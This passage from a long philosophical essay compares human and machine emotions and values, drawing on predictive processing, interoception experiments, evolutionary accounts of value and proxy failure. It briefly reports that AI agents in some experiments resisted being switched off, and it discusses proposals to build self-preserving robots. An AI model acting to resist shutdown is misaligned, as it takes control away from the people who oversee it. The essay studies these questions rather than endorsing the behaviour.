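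### What constructionists say about machines

Constructionism could be read as allowing for emotions in AI systems. On this view, human fear consists of signals plus learned concepts, and a language model has learned the concepts from billions of sentences. Researchers have also found internal patterns for emotion concepts in language models that affect what the models write.

Constructionists can answer that language models lack core affect. In *Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020), Barrett argues that a brain's most important job is to run a body, by predicting what the body will need and supplying it in time. She treats mood as a rough summary of how that is going. A language model has no body to run, so on this theory it has emotion concepts but not the core affect that people use them to interpret. Constructionists can therefore deny that emotions have fingerprints without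 holding that people and machines are alike. The theory does suggest that the gap would be narrower for a system that had to keep itself going and whose internal signals reflected how well it was doing.

Barrett's most direct statements about AI concern a different question, whether machines can recognise emotions in people. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and four scientists with differing views reviewed the evidence on faces and warned companies that detecting a scowl is not the same as detecting anger. People scowl less than half the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

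Sarma and Hay (2016), who follow Panksepp, draw a more practical conclusion in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They propose that human values consist of values shared with other mammals, plus human cognition and several millennia of culture, and that an AI system could use the mammalian part as its first guess about what people want. This would give the system a better model of human values, but it would not give it feelings unless its designers also built something that did for the system what Panksepp's circuits do for a rat.

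Johnston observes that chess programs beat every human player by brute calculation, whereas a human master's interest in winning directs attention to what matters on the board. But he admits that a jaded master who no longer cares about chess might still see deeply into positions and describe them as beautiful or weak. So someone can lose the feeling but keep much of the discernment it made possible. A language model trained on the writing of people who cared might be in a similar position, except that it may never have cared.

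## How the predicting brain estimates the body's needs

Thirst can fade while the body is still short of water. When a gardener who has been digging since breakfast drinks a glass of water, her thirst fades within a minute or so, but the water takes ten minutes or more to make much difference to her blood. Thirst is a useful test of direct access because it seems to need no interpretation. If anything puts people in direct contact with what is good or bad for them, it should be a bodily need like this, or the unpleasantness that comes with it.

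Predictive processing can explain this. On this theory, the brain guesses the causes of its inputs and uses its errors to correct the guesses, so the gardener's brain can lower its estimate of the shortage as soon as she swallows. The idea goes back to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the 1860s described perception as unconscious inference. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, apply it to interoception, the process by which the brain senses and estimates the body's state. The "beliefs" in their theory are probability distributions that nerve cells encode in their activity, not conscious thoughts.

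### A guess, a signal and an error

The brain starts with a prior, a guess that it makes before the signal arrives and that carries some uncertainty. The gap between the signal and the guess is the prediction error. How far the error moves the guess depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a noisy signal has low precision and counts for little. For a single quantity the rule is

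estimate = prior + w × (signal − prior),

where w is the signal's precision divided by the precision of the signal and the prior added together. The learning rule for the child who shoves other children had the same form, but here precision sets the size of the correction.

Suppose 0 stands for the gardener's normal level of water and higher numbers mean a greater shortage. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the signal from her body reads 2. While she is busy digging, her brain treats the signal as noisy, with a variance of 4. Its precision is 0.25, so w is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.4. When she sits down and notices how she feels, the variance drops to 0.25. The precision is now 4, so w is 4/5, or 0.8, and the estimate is 1.6. With the same signal, she has gone from barely noticing her thirst to getting up for a drink.

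Her expectations matter too. If she got badly dehydrated yesterday and her prior is now 1, the estimate while she digs is 1.2 instead of 0.4. If the theory is right, she feels the estimate in each case, and the signal is only one input to it.

### Regulating the body ahead of need

A brain can get rid of a prediction error by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Theorists call the second option active inference. On Seth and Friston's account, when someone reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. They think the brain controls the organs in the same way. A prediction about blood pressure or blood sugar serves as a set-point, the level that reflexes act to restore. On this view, someone blushes because the brain predicts the bodily sensations of embarrassment and the blood vessels widen to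 fulfil the prediction.

The body's set-points can move. Allostasis is the regulation of the body ahead of need, as when blood pressure begins to rise before a person stands up. In Seth and Friston's example of low blood sugar, reflexes can release stored sugar, or the brain can temporarily turn down the precision of the alarm so that the person can cook a meal. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* points out that adjusting set-points well requires a forecast of the body's future state, which requires an accurate estimate of its present one. So the levels that the body maintains from minute to minute also depend on inference.

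Barrett and Simmons (2015) argue that people's sense of their own bodies relies especially on prediction. Signals from the organs are noisy, and many travel along slow nerve fibres. The layer of cortex that amplifies incoming signals is also not fully developed in the areas that issue predictions about the organs, so they expect these predictions to change slowly when they are wrong. They conclude that bodily feeling is largely "a construction of beliefs" that the actual state of the body constrains. They cite a study in which people looked at pictures of food, and higher blood sugar reduced the response in the middle of the insula, which receives signals from the organs, but not at the front, where they think the predictions originate.

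Much of this case rests on anatomy. Seth and Friston conceded in 2016 that direct evidence for or against such predictions was "still lacking". A later paper from Barrett's group, *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, still describes the predictions' route as a hypothesis.

### Hunger neurons that respond before the meal

Some of the clearest evidence of anticipation comes from hungry mice. When a mouse goes without food, AgRP neurons, a group of cells deep in its brain, become more active. If researchers switch these neurons on in a well-fed mouse, it eats voraciously. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional view that these neurons respond mainly to hormones and nutrients in the blood, so the drive to eat lasts until a meal restores those hormones and nutrients.

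In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) made the neurons glow when active and measured the glow through an optical fibre. When mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the signal was 37% lower five minutes later. On average, 96% of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not reach lowered the signal by 39% after two minutes. When the researchers removed accessible food, the activity rose again, about ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

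Chen and colleagues think these neurons anticipate what the meal will do, since their activity doesn't simply track the state of the blood. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) reports that the sight and smell of food quiet them only briefly, while calories have a slower, lasting effect. We would expect this pattern if the early response is a forecast that the body can correct.

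It is less clear that the neurons estimate need. Chen and colleagues suggest that the drop in activity stops a mouse from searching once it has found food. The mouse then eats even though the neurons have gone quiet, so their activity at that moment can't be all there is to its hunger. People often feel hungrier when a meal appears, and nobody knows what a mouse feels when it sees food. The experiment shows that a brain signal closely tied to a bodily need can change before the need does, but not that the feeling of hunger changes with the signal.

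### False heartbeats and paced hearts

In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) played 34 people a heartbeat through headphones for a minute before giving them an electric shock. The heartbeat was supposedly their own, but sometimes it was faster or slower than the real one. People rated identical shocks as more painful after the fast heartbeat than after the slow one. The average difference was a little over half as large as its spread across participants (an effect size of 0.57). In a second experiment, with 29 people, the researchers replaced the heartbeat with a tone, and the effect was much weaker.

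Someone who hears their heart racing might guess that they ought to report more pain. The tones make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a fast tone gives people less reason to make that guess than a racing heartbeat does.

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, used light to speed up the hearts of mice. They made the heart muscle sensitive to light with a virus, then fitted the mice with vests that carried a small lamp. Its flashes drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two. When this happened on only one side of a box, the mice spent as much time on that side as on the other, so the racing heart didn't seem unpleasant in itself. But on a raised platform with both walled and open arms, the mice avoided the open arms more than other mice did.

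The researchers also trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water. The paced mice pressed as often as the others until one press in ten began to bring a mild shock. The others then kept pressing almost as often as before, while the paced mice slowed down, and three of the eight never finished the session. When the researchers silenced the back of the insula in six paced mice, all six completed their fifty presses despite the shocks, compared with one of six paced mice with a working insula. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range for a mouse, didn't make mice more cautious in the tests of exploration.

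Predictive processing can easily explain why the effect differs between safe and risky places. Suppose a racing heart is four times as likely in danger as in safety. If a mouse's brain starts out giving danger a probability of 1%, a racing heart raises it to about 4%. If it starts at 20%, the same heartbeat raises it to 50%. The experiment shows that a change in the heart can cause a change in behaviour, and that the effect depends on the setting. It doesn't show that mouse brains do anything like this calculation, because two alarm signals that have no effect separately but cause caution together would produce the same behaviour.

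### Could any result count against the theory?

The participants' own hearts slowed slightly when they heard the fast heartbeat. Parrotta and colleagues count this as support, because hearts usually slow when people expect pain. But active inference also says that the body acts to fulfil predictions, so if the hearts had sped up to match the sound, that could have counted as support too. They had good reason to predict the slowdown, since many earlier studies had found it, but the general theory would have fitted either result.

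The arithmetic is just as flexible, because with a prior of 0 and a signal of 2, choosing the right precision can give any estimate between 0 and 2. If the gardener's reported thirst is 1.1, a theorist can say that the variance of the signal must have been about 0.82. That explains the report only if someone has measured the variance independently.

Some of the theory's more specific predictions have failed. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, a review, describes an experiment in which Iodice and colleagues gave cyclists false feedback about their heart rate. Feedback that was too fast made the ride feel harder. The researchers expected feedback that was too slow to make it feel easier, but it didn't. Parrotta's participants showed the same lopsided pattern, since they found the shock no less painful with the slow heartbeat than with the true one. A supporter of the theory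 could say that the brain gives more weight to signs of danger than to signs of safety. That may well be true, but it adds to the theory and needs to be tested on new data.

One way to test claims about precision is to measure how well each person senses their own body. *What I see and what I feel* describes an experiment in which 20 people cycled through virtual hills while the actual resistance stayed the same. According to the review, the effect of the false hills on the riders' feelings and sense of effort depended on how well they could detect signals from inside their bodies. This is the right kind of test, but it requires a good measure of bodily sensing, and the most common one is poor.

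In that task, which Rainer Schandry introduced in 1981, people count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. Anyone who knows that hearts beat about seventy times a minute can do quite well by estimating how much time has passed. In 1999 Sabine Windmann and colleagues changed the heart rates of patients with pacemakers and found that the patients' counts barely changed. A strong prior and an imprecise signal would produce this result, as predictive processing proposes, but the patients might also have been guessing because they couldn't feel their hearts at all. Scores on heartbeat tasks also have a limited connection with what people feel and do. *Having the Heart to Exercise Control* reports that the scores made no difference to how long people could exercise at a set intensity or how hard it felt, although they did matter when people chose their own pace.

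The experiments on mice don't depend on heartbeat tasks, so they are better evidence that the brain anticipates and interprets the state of the body. But we can't learn from them how that feels.

### Processed but still direct

A defender of felt contact can accept all of this and still call thirst direct in Johnston and Tappolet's sense, since the gardener doesn't derive it from her other beliefs. Some processing is also unavoidable, because it begins almost at once. *Beyond heartbeats* points out that signals from the heart, lungs and gut combine in the brainstem before they reach the cortex.

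This reply is sound, but a direct feeling can still mislead. In 1984 Phillips and colleagues kept seven healthy older men and seven younger ones from drinking for 24 hours. Afterwards the older men were less thirsty and drank less, although their blood showed that they needed water at least as much. They felt their thirst as directly as the younger men did, but it was a worse guide to how much water they needed.

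The example of the reward model showed that directness in this sense doesn't set people apart from machines. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) even proposes giving artificial agents a direct link to their own internal state. A defender therefore has to say more about why the state of the body matters to people and animals.

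### Preferences written as expectations

An estimate of 1.6 is bad for the gardener only because her body needs to be near 0. Active inference expresses both this need and her beliefs about what will happen as probabilities, whereas most theories of choice would treat the need as a separate preference. In active inference, an agent prefers outcomes to which its model assigns a higher prior probability, and it acts to avoid surprise. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is larger for less likely outcomes.

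Suppose the gardener's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being well hydrated this afternoon and 0.1 to being dehydrated. The surprise is about 0.11 for the first and 2.30 for the second. If she keeps digging, she has a 70% chance of ending up dehydrated, so her average surprise will be

0.7 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 0.11 ≈ 1.64.

If she has a drink, the chance is only 5%, and the average is

0.05 × 2.30 + 0.95 × 0.11 ≈ 0.22.

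So she has a drink. Fuller versions of the theory also give credit to actions that provide useful information.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, accept that expected states then replace desired ones. An animal with the wrong expectations wouldn't survive long, as in their example of a rabbit that expects to visit foxes. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* also treats intentions as expectations, so a hungry person who intends to open the fridge expects their arm to move.

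This sounds wrong as a description of people. A prisoner may be certain that dinner will be cold soup and still not want it. Supporters have to distinguish a forecast, which should change with the evidence, from a prior that expresses a preference and should stay fixed. The gardener's 70% is a forecast and her 0.9 is a preference. If the 0.9 were a forecast, a run of dry afternoons would lower it, and she would gradually stop minding dehydration.

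Once the two are separate, it isn't obvious what calling the preference an expectation adds. Any set of preferences can be written as a probability distribution by scoring each outcome for how much the agent likes it, raising e to the power of each score, and scaling the results so that they add up to one. An agent that maximized ln p as a reward would also choose the drink. A preference can therefore have the same mathematical form as a prediction, but this doesn't show that wanting something is a way of predicting it.

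### Feeling better as falling error

Joffily and Coricelli use the same framework to explain valence. They define it as

valence = −dF/dt,

where F is free energy, which under simplifying assumptions amounts to prediction error, and dF/dt is how fast it is rising. An agent's state is positive while error falls and negative while it rises.

Suppose a father is waiting for his daughter, who is late, and his prediction error, measured every ten minutes, is 2, 3, 5, 6 and 3. The error rises faster and faster from 2 to 5, which the model classifies as fear, then more slowly from 5 to 6, which it classifies as unhappiness. Then she sends a message, the error drops to 3, and he is relieved. If the error then fell faster and faster, he would be hopeful, and as the fall slowed, he would be happy.

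Joffily and Coricelli also argue that an agent should learn faster from new evidence when its valence is negative, because rising error suggests that the world has changed. They simulated an agent that does this. The agent has valence in the thin sense that a positive or negative sign affects its learning, which is no reason to think that it feels anything.

Under this definition, valence is zero whenever error holds steady, however large it is, so a toothache that stays equally bad for a day should feel neutral. A supporter could answer that the pain keeps causing new errors at some level of the brain, but would then need to specify which level matters for how the person feels.

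If the proposal is roughly right, valence depends on what a person already expects. A daughter's text at eleven at night saying "on my way home" relieves a father who feared an accident, but alarms one who thought she was asleep upstairs. Valence can also improve when a person's circumstances don't. A man who stops opening his bank statements gets fewer nasty surprises and may well feel better for a while. On this account, falling prediction error is only a proxy for things going well by a person's own standards.

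### Whether a prior can be a value

In this framework, the standards are the priors that stay fixed, such as the gardener's prior of 0.9 for being well hydrated. Such a prior represents a value only if there is a value it could misdescribe.

In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper has made a mistake. The gardener's forecast is like the detective's record, while her preference is like the shopping list. The preference represents a state of her body, but when she gets dehydrated, her body has to change, not the preference. The preference isn't a report about what she values, so it can't be a false report.

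On this reading, the prior is the value itself, or at least something simpler and related to it. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, similarly hold that a system can have a goal without knowing it, as long as it steers towards a preferred state. *How mood tunes prediction* likewise uses "error" to mean a mismatch between the states an organism expects and the states it is in, without implying that the organism holds a false belief.

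A set-point can still be bad without misdescribing anything. During an infection, the body defends a higher temperature than usual, which often helps to fight the infection but can become dangerous. The raised set-point is a proxy for recovery, and maintaining it doesn't always help the body recover.

A value such as independence is also very different from a need for water or a stable temperature. Joffily and Coricelli mention that a complex agent's model might include social rank or moral norms, but their simulations don't show how such a standard would form. If one can form, the theory plausibly explains why the lawyer felt nothing when she became a partner. A standard that her career failed to meet could have produced errors for years, which she blamed on long hours. She would have had the value all along but could have discovered it only by working out what the errors had in common.

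The mathematics doesn't restrict such priors to living things, so anyone who thinks that only organisms have values of their own needs another reason. One possible reason is that bad priors can kill an organism. A rabbit that expects to visit foxes gets eaten, whereas a simulated agent with equally bad priors only gets a low score.

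## Where human values come from: bodies, evolution and upbringing

Heylighen bases his account of value on dangers to an organism's survival, such as a rabbit's risk of being killed if it visits foxes. If he is right, human values are first-hand in a way that an AI system's can't be, because people have something at stake before anyone teaches them anything. This would support the asymmetry claim if that claim is about whose values they are rather than who knows about them. But people also get much of what they value from parents, teachers and the language they grow up speaking, so it isn't obvious that human values are first-hand at all.

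### How staying alive could create values

In a drought, a plant sends its roots deeper, while a river just stops running. Heylighen attributes this difference to the way living things constantly rebuild their own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"). This rebuilding requires a steady supply of food or light, and the organism dies if it stops. Some conditions therefore help an organism survive and others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks this is how things first came to be good or bad for something.

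Natural selection favoured organisms that could reject harmful options before these killed them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called the mechanisms responsible vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry may avoid being poisoned. Even a single cell has a simple selector in its membrane, which lets in food and keeps out toxins. Selectors that evolved later tend to detect danger earlier. Pain makes a walker pull back from a thorn, but someone who recognises a thorn bush can walk around it. In people, the selectors also include beliefs and social norms, so the argument applies to morality as well as metabolism.

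A language model doesn't make its own parts, and the electricity it runs on plays no role in what it writes. If the power fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff have to restart it. Its goals come from its users. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values". In some experiments, AI agents have resisted being switched off, which appears to conflict with his claim that they take no steps to keep themselves running. But Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this behaviour to the pursuit of goals rather than to a survival instinct, so it doesn't show that these agents have the kind of stake Heylighen describes.

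Heylighen's own description of how AI systems learn raises a bigger difficulty. He calls reinforcement learning a form of vicarious selection and says that users' demands shape AI systems as the demands of survival shaped organisms. A language model therefore has selectors too, but they favour useful answers rather than the model's survival. The argument depends on the claim that selectors give a system its own values only if they serve its continued existence.

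### Whose purposes the selectors serve

Heylighen describes vicarious selectors as proxies for natural selection, and he compares the values people can state to the tip of an iceberg. A toddler who spits out spinach doesn't know that bitter foods are often poisonous, so the toddler can't say what the dislike is for, even though it is the toddler's own. If the argument works, it shows that people possess their values, and it gives reason to expect that they will often be wrong about what those values are.

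The argument also raises a doubt about whether humans own their values in a way that AI systems don't. Natural selection favours traits that spread genes, but few people value spreading their genes. A couple who use contraception for twenty years prevent the outcome that led selection to favour sexual desire, but they aren't mistaken about their own values. If an AI system's preferences are not its own because training selected them for their usefulness to someone else, we could say much the same about human sexual desire.

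Heylighen could reply that genes, unlike users, have no purposes for anyone to serve, and that what helps genes to spread usually helps the organism too. This reply works well for hunger and pain, but less well for Pacific salmon, which stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. Heylighen counts reproduction as part of autopoiesis, so on his account the salmon's drive to spawn is an inherent value. This implies that a value can be inherent even when acting on it kills the animal that has it.

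### What genes can specify

Genes can build a mechanism that responds to bitterness because they also build the taste receptors and the nerves that lead from them. A value like honesty is harder to build in, and some alignment researchers argue that genes can't specify such values directly. They compare the genome to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict where in the network that concept will be, so the engineer can't write code in advance that detects when the system is thinking about trees and rewards it.

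A child forms a concept of lying over years of experience, and the pattern of connections that encodes it probably differs from one child to the next. So the child's genes, fixed at conception, can't specify a circuit that reads this pattern. The layout of a brain can vary a lot. In people born blind, for example, areas that handle vision in sighted people take on other functions.

On this view, genes can only build in responses to simple cues the body can detect, such as a sweet taste, a loud noise or perhaps the rough outline of a face, and the rest has to be learned. A girl who hates lying would have learned to hate it from what happened when she lied and when others lied to her. This resembles AI training, in which a fairly simple reward signal shapes a system that forms its own concepts. Proponents find the resemblance encouraging because it suggests that a learner can come to value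 something abstract even if nobody could specify it in advance.

Experience can also shape responses that seem built in. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people from sixteen societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, but the illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers from the Kalahari. So an immediate response that reasoning can't shift, like many moral intuitions, may still be learned.

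Critics of the argument point to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick follows the first large thing it sees moving nearby, normally its mother. The chick doesn't need an inborn concept of a mother, because a rough cue at the right time is enough, and learning then makes the attachment more specific. The mechanism fails if the first moving thing is a person. The critics suggest that genes could promote empathy in a similar way, using cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice. Defenders can accept imprinting, since it relies on a simple visual cue, but they doubt that any such cue could distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

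Another objection is that genes could target bodily variables that the brain infers, such as how hungry the animal is, and leave the brain to learn what affects them. Animals had systems for regulating hunger, arousal and the response to danger long before they had a cortex. As the newer parts of the brain learn, they come to predict the signals of these older systems, so the thought of a stranger with a gun sets off an old fear response even though no gene refers to guns. Genetic targets of this kind fit the fixed priors of predictive processing, such as the gardener's prior for being well hydrated.

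The objection is good because it explains how genes could influence feelings about things that didn't exist when those genes evolved. It is less clear how it would explain love for one's family, let alone honesty, and little direct evidence shows how far this influence extends to abstract concepts. Even if the critics are right, the genes supply only a bodily target, and a child still has to learn what lying is and come to be bothered by it.

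### Values learned from language

A more radical hypothesis is that human values are mostly concepts that people learn from language and culture. A child hears thousands of conversations in which "fair" turns up near "good" and "sneaky" near "bad". By learning to predict what people will say, the child works out how these concepts relate, much as a language model does. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to them. On this view, bodily needs take over when people are hungry or in danger, but people who are fed and safe spend much of their time doing what they think they should, which they have mostly learned from their culture.

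The hypothesis would explain why political opinions come in bundles. Suppose a man who wants lower taxes keeps hearing politicians he likes praise low taxes and gun ownership in the same speech. The two concepts move closer together in his mind, and some of his warmth towards low taxes spreads to guns, although neither opinion implies the other. The hypothesis would also explain why philosophers find it so hard to turn ordinary morality into a consistent theory, since this way of learning doesn't force the results to be consistent.

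If this is right, people get their value concepts second-hand, from the same kind of material that language models learn from. We could not then dismiss a model's values just because it learned them from what people said.

The hypothesis is speculative, and it probably overstates the role of language. Toddlers often try to comfort someone who is crying before they can say more than a few words, and chimpanzees console the losers of fights. The hypothesis also involves two steps, learning a concept and coming to value it, and only the first closely resembles learning to predict text. A con artist can understand fairness as well as anyone without valuing it. On this account, fairness becomes a value through its connection to reward and action, and in a child that connection depends partly on bodily reactions such as blushing and losing sleep. Heylighen could therefore accept most of the hypothesis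 and say that people learn the words from others but not what makes the words matter to them. A language model also goes through a second stage of training, which uses rewards, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether its value concepts drive its choices.

### When the brain's own proxies fail

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later just for the tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce proxy failure, their name for Goodhart's law and similar effects. They argue that it is a risk in brains as well as governments, because neither can do without proxies. Most goals are too complex to observe directly, and nobody can foresee every consequence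 of an action. Choosing consistently also requires a way to rank very different options.

John and colleagues argue that dopamine serves as the brain's proxy for value. Bursts of dopamine usually follow unexpected rewards and strengthen the connections between nerve cells that represent whatever led to the reward. Addictive drugs interfere with this signal, so the brain strengthens the connections behind drug use regardless of what the drug does to the person's life. Proxy failure therefore doesn't require deliberate cheating, although people did cheat Hanoi's rat bounty on purpose. Proxy failure also isn't inevitable, since many people who try a drug don't become addicted, and both self-control and the law limit the damage.

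Brains may also protect themselves by relying on many proxies at once. Separate circuits handle eating, drinking and mating, so one faulty signal can't easily control all behaviour. Heylighen says the body's selectors never combine their outputs into a single score, whereas John and colleagues think consistent choice implies one. People's choices are often inconsistent, which favours Heylighen's view, but someone who can afford a holiday or a new boiler, but not both, still has to compare them somehow.

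To call something a proxy failure, we have to say whose goal it fails. An addict's dopamine system responds to the drug as it responds to anything that triggers it, and the result is a failure only by the standard of what the addict wants for the rest of their life. John and colleagues agree that the verdict depends on the goal, and give the example of aspartame, a sweetener about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Sweetness is a proxy for energy, so a diet drink fails if the goal of tasting sweetness is to find calories, but succeeds if the drinker's goal is to lose weight.

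A man who chooses a diet drink because he cares about his health is using a faulty proxy, his evolved taste for sugar, for his own ends. His concern for his health is his own because he organises his choices around it, even when that means tricking his sense of taste. Those choices are better evidence that the value is his than anything about how his tastes evolved.

### People who don't care whether they survive

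A person can have values without valuing their own survival. An 88-year-old widower, for example, may no longer mind whether he lives another year, and may have told his doctor not to treat his next infection. He may still care whether his granddaughter finishes her degree, and be furious when a nurse lies to him about a test result.

Heylighen could reply that the man's body is still maintaining itself, and that his concern for others grew out of drives that helped his ancestors survive. This saves the theory but weakens the condition, because the man no longer has to want to go on living, as long as his body works to stay alive or his values came from bodies that did. It is hard to see how bodily processes such as kidney function contribute to his hatred of being lied to.

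A woman might let her persecutors burn her rather than renounce her faith. Heylighen can explain how people came to be capable of this, because he counts social norms among the selectors and allows that one selector can overrule another. An evolutionary biologist might add that a reputation for loyalty helped the relatives of earlier martyrs. But the woman herself is dying for her faith, not to help her relatives. Her parents taught her that faith, and she now values it above her life. If a standard that others taught her can become fully her own, even when it destroys the self-maintaining process that is supposed to give it force, we need a reason to think that this could never happen to a machine.

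A defender of the argument could say that the woman already had something to lose when she acquired her faith. Burning is a terrible sacrifice for her, while a program switched off halfway through a task loses nothing it cared about. This explains why her choice is admirable, but it doesn't show that every value has to put its owner's survival at risk. The widower, for example, still wants the truth even though he would lose nothing he cares about by dying tonight.

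*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) offers an account of ownership that explains both cases more easily. It argues that things could go well or badly for a system if it treats its memories, beliefs and projects as its own and evaluates its possible futures by them. One example is an agent whose past commitments guide its choices even when this hinders its other goals. The widower and the martyr both meet this standard, and an AI system could meet it without a body.

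Current language models may not meet this condition. Heylighen points out that a model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so a conversation that seems to upset it leaves a trace only in the text, which a user can delete. An agent that kept its own memories and stood by its earlier promises would be a better candidate, even if it did nothing to keep itself running.

### Robots with something to lose

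Man and Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), propose giving intelligent machines a goal of their own, self-preservation. They base this on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their internal conditions within survivable limits. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a low battery or a damaged sensor could be such a condition for a machine, but only if it affects how the machine controls its behaviour, so a chatbot that just reads a sentence about its battery doesn't qualify.

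Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, shows how to build such a need into a robot's reward:

reward = task reward − λ × c,

where c is the cost of letting internal conditions leave their safe range and λ sets how much that cost matters. Suppose a cleaning robot has 21% of its charge left, and each percentage point below 20% costs 1. If it cleans another room, it earns 5 but ends up at 12%, so c is 8. With λ set to 1, cleaning is worth 5 − 8 = −3, while returning to the charger is worth 0, so the robot goes back. With λ set to 0.5, cleaning is worth 1 and the robot carries on.

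Candia-Rivera suggests that this kind of reward may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal trouble. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that, because a room worth 20 would still outweigh the penalty for running the battery down. An engineer chose λ and the 20% limit, but that alone doesn't show that the need isn't the robot's own, because no animal chose how much its thirst should count against its hunger either.

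Researchers disagree about what such a machine would have. Candia-Rivera denies that artificial systems have any "existential concern" and treats their internal signals as computational stand-ins for it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ranks its needs according to what it expects to encounter, and argues that there must be something it is like to be that agent. The agent makes its final choice by a single criterion, but its model keeps each need separate, so plenty of one thing can't make up for a lack of another. The argument depends on feeling being the same thing as this way of handling needs. Anyone who doubts this will regard the agent as only a sophisticated thermostat, and observing it can't resolve the disagreement because both sides expect the same behavior.

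Heylighen objects instead that a robot's body is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity, while an organism responds to tiny changes in a huge number of conditions. That is true of today's robots, but it is a difference of degree, and he allows that something other than a biological organism might one day have feelings. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, objects that people can copy and reset software but cannot restore an organism from a backup. If the cleaning robot's battery runs out, it loses very little, because it carries on as before once someone charges it.

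Engineers could make the loss permanent, for instance by building a robot that forgets everything it has learned when its power fails. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) recommends mortal machines of roughly this kind, in the hope that they would learn to care for others as well as themselves. But *Functional Emotion Without Character* warns that a machine with its own stakes won't necessarily have values that suit people, and that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. Giving a machine something to lose might make its values more its own without improving them.

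### Why a value's origin doesn't settle whose it is

Belrose argues that history often separates the real thing from a fake. A forged banknote could be physically identical to a genuine one and still be a forgery because of where it came from. Belrose sees a similar difference between organisms, which develop by organising themselves, and computers, which people design to carry out whatever program they are given. Belrose concludes that AI systems remain controlled by their programming even if they learn to change it, and so can't have purposes of their own in the sense that matters morally.

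The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a human example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work. Beth is equally talented but has many other interests, so her dean secretly has her brainwashed until her values match Ann's. They now want the same things equally strongly, yet most people feel that Beth's devotion isn't her own, at least at first. So whether an agent's values are its own may depend on more than what those values are now.

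The problem with Beth's brainwashing seems to be that it bypassed her judgement and replaced values she already had. Early upbringing bypasses judgement too, since a two-year-old doesn't learn to share her toys by assessing arguments. But she has no settled values yet to override, and we don't say that her generosity at thirty belongs to her parents. A language model at the start of its training is more like the toddler than like Beth. The toddler will later be able to reconsider what her parents taught her, as the man who left his church at twenty did. If an AI system could never do anything similar, that would be a better reason to call its values borrowed than the fact that people trained it.

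According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them regardless of what is really right or good. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. In these arguments, natural selection undermines our values in the same way that the pill undermines her belief.

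Some of these arguments target something specific, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or the preference for our own species, while others target morality as a whole. Sharon Street, for example, argues that if moral truths were independent of our attitudes, evolution would be extremely unlikely to have led us to them. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this view to etiquette, since we don't stop using forks when we learn that a different history would have produced different table manners.

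If a debunking argument succeeds, it shows that a value is unjustified, but the value still belongs to the person who holds it. The woman's belief about baobabs was hers all along, and she would have bet money on it. A man who learns that the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred his ancestors' rivals may decide to give up that desire, but it is still his own. Heylighen thinks that evolution gives human values their force, while debunkers think it gives us reason to distrust them. Both could be right, because people can be better off without a value that is fully their own.

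The lawyer might discover that she got her ambition from a father who never made partner himself. That would give her a reason to ask whether she still wants to live by it. But many people also get their love of music from their fathers, and we still consider it their own.

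## Whether a language model's value words are connected to what they describe

Children learn many of their value words from their parents. For example, a mother might see her six-year-old daughter pull the legs off a beetle and tell her that this is cruel. The girl can connect the new word with the beetle, her mother's face and the time a door closed on her own fingers. A language model trained only on text has no such links, so on the grounding reading of the asymmetry claim, only the girl's word is about cruelty.

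### The Chinese room

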